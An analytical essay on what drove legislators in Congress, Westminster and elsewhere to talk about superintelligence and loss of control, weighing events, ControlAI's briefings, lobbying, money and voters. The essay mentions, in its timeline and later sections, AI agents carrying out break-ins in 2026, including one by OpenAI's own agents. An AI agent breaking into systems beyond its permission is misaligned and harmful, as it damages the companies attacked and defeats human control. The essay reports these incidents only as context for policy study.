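Nobody seems to have published a sound year-by-year count of "AGI", "superintelligence" or "existential risk" in congressional or parliamentary records. The closest study, *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025), covers AI of every kind. It uses software and hand coding to analyse speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Talk of AI rose steeply in all four after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mainly because members were discussing ethics and regulation.

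Talk of AI rose in four very different legislatures, which suggests a common cause, and ChatGPT is the obvious one. But ChatGPT can't explain why members then described AI in different ways. Americans emphasised defence, while Singaporeans talked about innovation and workers' skills.

The European Parliament hardly changed how it described AI. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied its documents from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the research institute where Goldmann works, reports that ChatGPT had little effect on the narratives in them. Members kept presenting AI as something governments could manage through coordinated regulation. They were already working on the EU's AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, so they may have already settled on a description and had little reason to replace it.

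Both studies end in 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 and the break-ins. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more recent but covers only one point in time, probably the winter of 2025–26. It used one AI model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. Roughly 20 of the 535 members scored highly. The post names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. Seven of them, including six Republicans, worried mainly or only about losing a race to China. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members.

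The author admits that the scores are noisy. For example, Brett Guthrie is on the list although his remarks about minerals and broadband were about China, not AGI. The post is still reasonable evidence that only a small minority in Congress spoke seriously about AGI three years after ChatGPT's release, but it can't show whether that minority was growing.

### What came before the events

The dates of particular speeches and bills are better evidence on timing than any count, and timing matters because an event cannot have caused language that legislators were already using.

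| Event | Language before it | Language after it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | House members had raised AGI and loss of control in 2018, mostly as distant ideas | senators heard testimony about extinction in 2023 |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | a congressional commission had called for a race to AGI in November 2024 | members described China as close behind |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed testing for loss of control, and peers had debated a moratorium | Sanders and Casar proposed a ban in Congress |

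People were talking about a race to AGI before DeepSeek made it seem closer. The British campaign for a ban also began before the break-in. Alex Sobel introduced his bill in September 2026, but ControlAI's draft dates from May. In March, he had already proposed an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

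The break-in fits the timing much better in Congress, where Sanders and Greg Casar announced their ban less than two months after it.

### Executives and the people who leave them

Most legislators know little about how AI works, so they ask the people who build it and may pick up their descriptions. Leach found that industry witnesses dominated the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, and she cites a precedent from the privacy debate. The law scholar Ari Waldman studied more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. In every one, technology executives described privacy as users' control over their data. Leach adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, adopted the same idea.

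When Sanders announced the ban, he argued for it by saying that the leaders of the big AI companies "acknowledge that they are losing control" of their technology, Axios reported. An admission like that helps a politician who is not an expert, because a company has little obvious reason to call its own product uncontrollable.

Legislators decided for themselves how to respond to executives' warnings. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing less than five months after Sam Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Sanders warned of a danger that executives had described and proposed a remedy that would end their main project.

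Some members also needed little help from executives. *What Washington Says About AGI* notes that three of the members most concerned about safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Their training may have made the warnings easier to judge, though it cannot explain why Hawley or Sanders changed their language.

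Employees who leave an AI company may be more persuasive than its executives because they no longer have a product to sell. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Rozen reported for Reuters that his warning drew a reaction from a wider range of lawmakers than earlier warnings from the two companies' staff had. Some of these lawmakers did not often speak forcefully in debates about AI.

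Congress had heard similar warnings before, including from the former OpenAI employee William Saunders in 2024. The most likely reason Coxon's warning reached more members is that the break-ins that summer had made a loss of control easier to believe. His accusations also spread unusually fast on the social media platform X, and the midterm elections were two months away.

### ControlAI's briefings

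ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it knew none of them. Its staff ask for a meeting, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and invite the member to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament.

García Martínez (2025) describes her meetings as one of the group's policy advisers in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 legislators. Slightly over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By the time she wrote a sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she had held twice as many meetings.

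The fullest assessment of the campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a colleague. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff helped to found, and they declare this conflict of interest. They report that by 5 May 2026 the campaign had held more than 160 meetings and 125 legislators had signed the statement. About three staff members did most of this work.

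The statement asks for binding regulation and does not mention a ban, so the signatures do not show how many legislators wanted one.

#### How persuasive were the meetings?

Of the legislators who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5 percent signed after it. At that rate, 160 meetings, each with a different unconvinced legislator, would produce about 78 signatures. The remaining 47 or so would have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. Some of them probably already agreed with ControlAI or had heard about the campaign from a colleague.

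lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that its rate of about 94 recruits a year is among the fastest. This depends on counting every kind of legislator. Only 93 of the 125 sat at Westminster, divided almost equally between the two Houses. A comparison with two of the other campaigns looks different when it separates MPs from peers:

| Campaign | MPs recruited per year | Peers recruited per year |
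|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, for AI regulation | about 35 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | about 35 | about 10 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | about 87 | not counted |

ControlAI was unusually successful at recruiting in the Lords. Among MPs, it recruited at about the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. That comparison is slightly unfair to ControlAI, because MPs had been arguing about climate change and Europe for years, while few of them had thought about superintelligence.

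Baroness Foster, like Lord Hunt, thanked ControlAI for its help in the January 2026 debate on a moratorium, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Foster saw the second such debate in a month as a sign of growing concern. But ControlAI says its work "led to" both debates (Andrea), so the number of debates partly reflects how hard the group campaigned.

Lord Fairfax had warned of human extinction 17 months before ControlAI's outreach began, so the group cannot claim that its briefings first raised his concern. They may have influenced his later move from supporting audits to supporting a prohibition, but he based his question to ministers on the MI5 warning, which the House of Lords Library dates to 16 October 2025. An official warning let peers raise the subject without relying on a campaign group, even though the Library's briefing also said that experts were unsure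 how likely a loss of control was.

#### From Britain to other countries

Success in one country helps ControlAI in the next. According to ControlAI, its British staff started without any supporters, but its staff in Canada, Germany and the United States could begin by saying that dozens of British lawmakers already recognised the threat. The legislators who support its campaign in different countries therefore did not all reach the same conclusion independently.

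In Canada, one ControlAI staff member met 100 legislators in about nine months, according to lgonza. Several witnesses at the hearings there also came from ControlAI or had close ties to it, so the campaign could affect the language both by briefing legislators and by helping to supply witnesses.

ControlAI's reach in Congress was smaller. By spring 2026 its staff had met 18 members, or about 3 percent of the total, and aides in more than 90 offices. ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials in support of a ban. These contacts may have prepared some offices for the break-in, but 18 members are too few to explain the breadth of the reaction Rozen described in September.

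Other groups were also active in Washington, including the AI Policy Network, for which Mark Beall testified to the House's China committee in June 2025. Jill Tokuda prefaced her description of superintelligence as an existential threat with "your testimony makes clear", as quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. She may have held that view already, but the exchange is unusually direct evidence of a legislator adopting an advocate's description. Beall also alarmed Dusty Johnson, who still concluded that America had to win the race.

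### Do stories and briefings change legislators?

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested ways of getting legislators' attention. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar about AI. Each office received one of six versions of the email at random. Each version combined one of three approaches with one of two subjects.

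| Approach | Competition and the economy | Ethics and society |
|---|---|---|
| Story | growing rivalry between the US and China | the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition |
| Expert information | neutral facts with a fact sheet | neutral facts with a fact sheet |
| Control | background on the think tank | background on the think tank |

Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. They concluded that the two worked equally well.

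These percentages are relative to engagement with the control email. If, hypothetically, 50 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 64 would have engaged with the expert information and 67 with the story. The extra 14 or 17 offices would matter to a group trying to fill a webinar, but the great majority would have ignored every version.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators of both parties responded about as much to ethics as to economic competition. This is slight evidence against the idea that the description of AI as a race with China spread in Congress because legislators naturally find it more interesting than other descriptions.

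The experiment also found more engagement in legislatures with larger staffs and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Congress and the British Parliament are well staffed and had passed little AI legislation by 2023. If the same pattern applies to them, their members were more likely to engage with people promoting a particular narrative about AI.

Clicks by state legislators are weak evidence about national speeches. An aide may have clicked the link, and someone who opens a link may not agree with the content or repeat it months later. Schiff and Schiff did not measure speeches, bills or votes. State legislators are not responsible for treaties or the armed forces. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT was released, and their two examples, Chinese competition and a mistaken arrest, are very different from human extinction. A national legislator also hears from party leaders,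 lobbyists, experts and constituents at the same time, so one message competes with many others.

Adam Zelizer's experiment, which he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, was closer to ControlAI's method. He met about 75 legislators in a Southern state on behalf of a caucus, a group of legislators with a common interest. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random. This gave him about 300 cases in which a legislator had been briefed on a bill, and about 900 in which a legislator had not. Because he assigned the briefings at random, he could attribute differences in legislators' positions to the briefings.

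The Niskanen Center, a policy research organisation, describes Zelizer's work as an optimistic account of lawmakers who follow informed advice. This account makes it more plausible that ControlAI's meetings changed some minds. But Zelizer was working for a group of the legislators' own colleagues, and he dealt with ordinary bills they were already considering. It is harder for a stranger to persuade a legislator to help prevent human extinction.

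### Lobbying and campaign money

British ministers met AI companies far more often than they met campaigners. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, meetings with industry outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups together had 28.

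This fits how British politicians talked about AI. Ministers mostly talked about growth and about regulating AI where people use it, while the backbenchers whom ControlAI had briefed talked about superintelligence. However, technology ministers would have reasons to meet employers and promote growth even if no company lobbied them. The comparison is also incomplete, because MPs do not have to disclose their own meetings with companies.

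American lobbyists must report the subjects they work on. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, searches five years of these reports for any mention of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. This is a good way to measure how many lobbyists took an interest in AI policy, but it reveals little about AGI because a lobbyist for self-driving taxis counts as much as one opposing a ban on superintelligence.

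Political spending on AI has grown quickly. OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

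Members who fear an expensive campaign against them may avoid proposing strict rules, and the race with China gives them a respectable reason to do so. Money could therefore help explain why members of Congress kept describing AI as a race. It is a poor explanation for the push for a ban, because a ban would hurt the companies that spent the most. Spending can also follow a change in legislators' language. OpenAI greatly increased its spending in the year after Altman's first Senate hearing, when senators were already talking about licences.

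Companies sometimes lobby for more rules. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, promised to push Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. He also wanted global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On 9 September the company urged congressional offices to act. It may have been sincerely worried after its own agents' break-in, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer regulation, since Sanders and Casar had proposed banning superintelligence six days earlier.

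### What did voters want?

Politicians had good electoral reasons to talk about controlling AI. Public Citizen says years of polls show overwhelming support for regulating it. Most respondents to a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities. But a voter who wants regulation might have deepfakes, electricity bills or superintelligence in mind. The worry about jobs matches Sanders's February 2026 speech much better than his warning in December about the future of the human race.

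The electoral calendar does not explain Sanders's change in language very well. Vermont had re-elected him to a six-year term in 2024, so he was not on the ballot in November 2026, and he gave his most alarming speech after the midterms. He may have been trying to help his allies or shape the next presidential race. Casar, a House member, did face an election soon after he and Sanders announced the ban.

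British peers are a stronger counterexample. They never have to win an election, yet they discussed superintelligence repeatedly in January 2026, months before the main Commons chamber did.

lgonza's figures also suggest that constituents had little to do with most of the British signatures. People on ControlAI's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails in Britain, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. That is about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, whereas meetings won over nearly one unconvinced legislator in two. An email takes much less effort than a meeting, so the rates do not show which method is more efficient. They do show that a flood of letters from frightened voters was not the main cause.

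### A China committee asks about China

Some of the apparent change in Congress's language between 2023 and 2025 reflects a move from hearings in a privacy subcommittee to hearings in committees on commerce and China. That move would lead to less discussion of irresponsible companies and more about beating China, even if no individual member had changed their mind.

In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a blog post about the China committee's June 2025 hearing, Zvi complains that most of the talk assumed the important thing was for democracy to win. But Zvi also heard some excellent questions there, and the committee's job does not explain questions like Tokuda's about an American loss of control.

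Beall's change of emphasis is also hard to explain this way, since he warned the China committee about loss of control but stressed competitiveness at the House Oversight roundtable ten months later.

A committee's responsibilities change slowly, so they explain differences between committees better than changes in one legislator's language. In 2023, Blumenthal went from talking about job losses to talking about machines out of control within ten weeks, in the same subcommittee. Chairs can also take a subject from one subcommittee to another. Hawley held his September 2026 hearing on AI in a subcommittee whose other responsibilities include the census.

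### Persuasion or events?

People who think organised persuasion changed legislators' language disagree about who did the persuading. Leach blames the AI industry for teaching senators that AI was beneficial and unstoppable. lgonza calls ControlAI the major contributor to British parliamentarians' warnings about extinction, because legislators had made such strong public statements only in Britain. This argument is weak because Britain also had warnings from MI5 and the AI Security Institute. The dates are better evidence for ControlAI, since all 125 legislators had signed by May 2026 and so none was reacting to the Hugging Face break-in.

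Legislators usually attribute the change to events. Baroness Berger, who was leading ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that she "could not believe" how far she had to scroll to find news of the break-in (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). But she had been asking ministers about superintelligence since February, so the break-in gave her a real example of a danger she was already describing.

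She also wanted "serious and significant investment" in British AI, which ControlAI does not ask for in its statement. Legislators can combine a campaign's warning with their own aims, so her support for the group does not show that it supplied all her views.

Persuasion and events can work together, because an advocate's description may seem far-fetched to legislators until an event makes it credible. To separate their effects, researchers would need the dates of every briefing and every speech. If briefings mattered most, members should start talking about superintelligence soon after their own briefing, whatever is in the news, while briefed and unbriefed members should change their language at about the same time if events mattered most. Even then, the members who accept a briefing may already have been worried, and might have changed their language without one.

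A campaign could remove that problem by choosing whom to approach by lot. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that it selects 100 of 200 members at random for early briefings and leaves the others until later. After six months, 12 members of the early group and 4 of the other group have spoken about superintelligence, so the briefings account for about 8 speakers. Then an AI agent breaks into a company. A month later, there are two quite different possibilities:

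- The totals are 30 and 22. The break-in has added 18 speakers to each group, so it affected members equally whether or not the campaign had briefed them.
- The totals are 40 and 10. The break-in has added 28 speakers to the early group and only 6 to the other, so it mainly affected members who had already heard the argument.

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI. The nearest evidence from Congress is Rozen's report that lawmakers who did not often speak forcefully about AI joined in after Coxon's warning. That looks more like the first possibility, though aides in some of their offices may have attended a ControlAI briefing months earlier.
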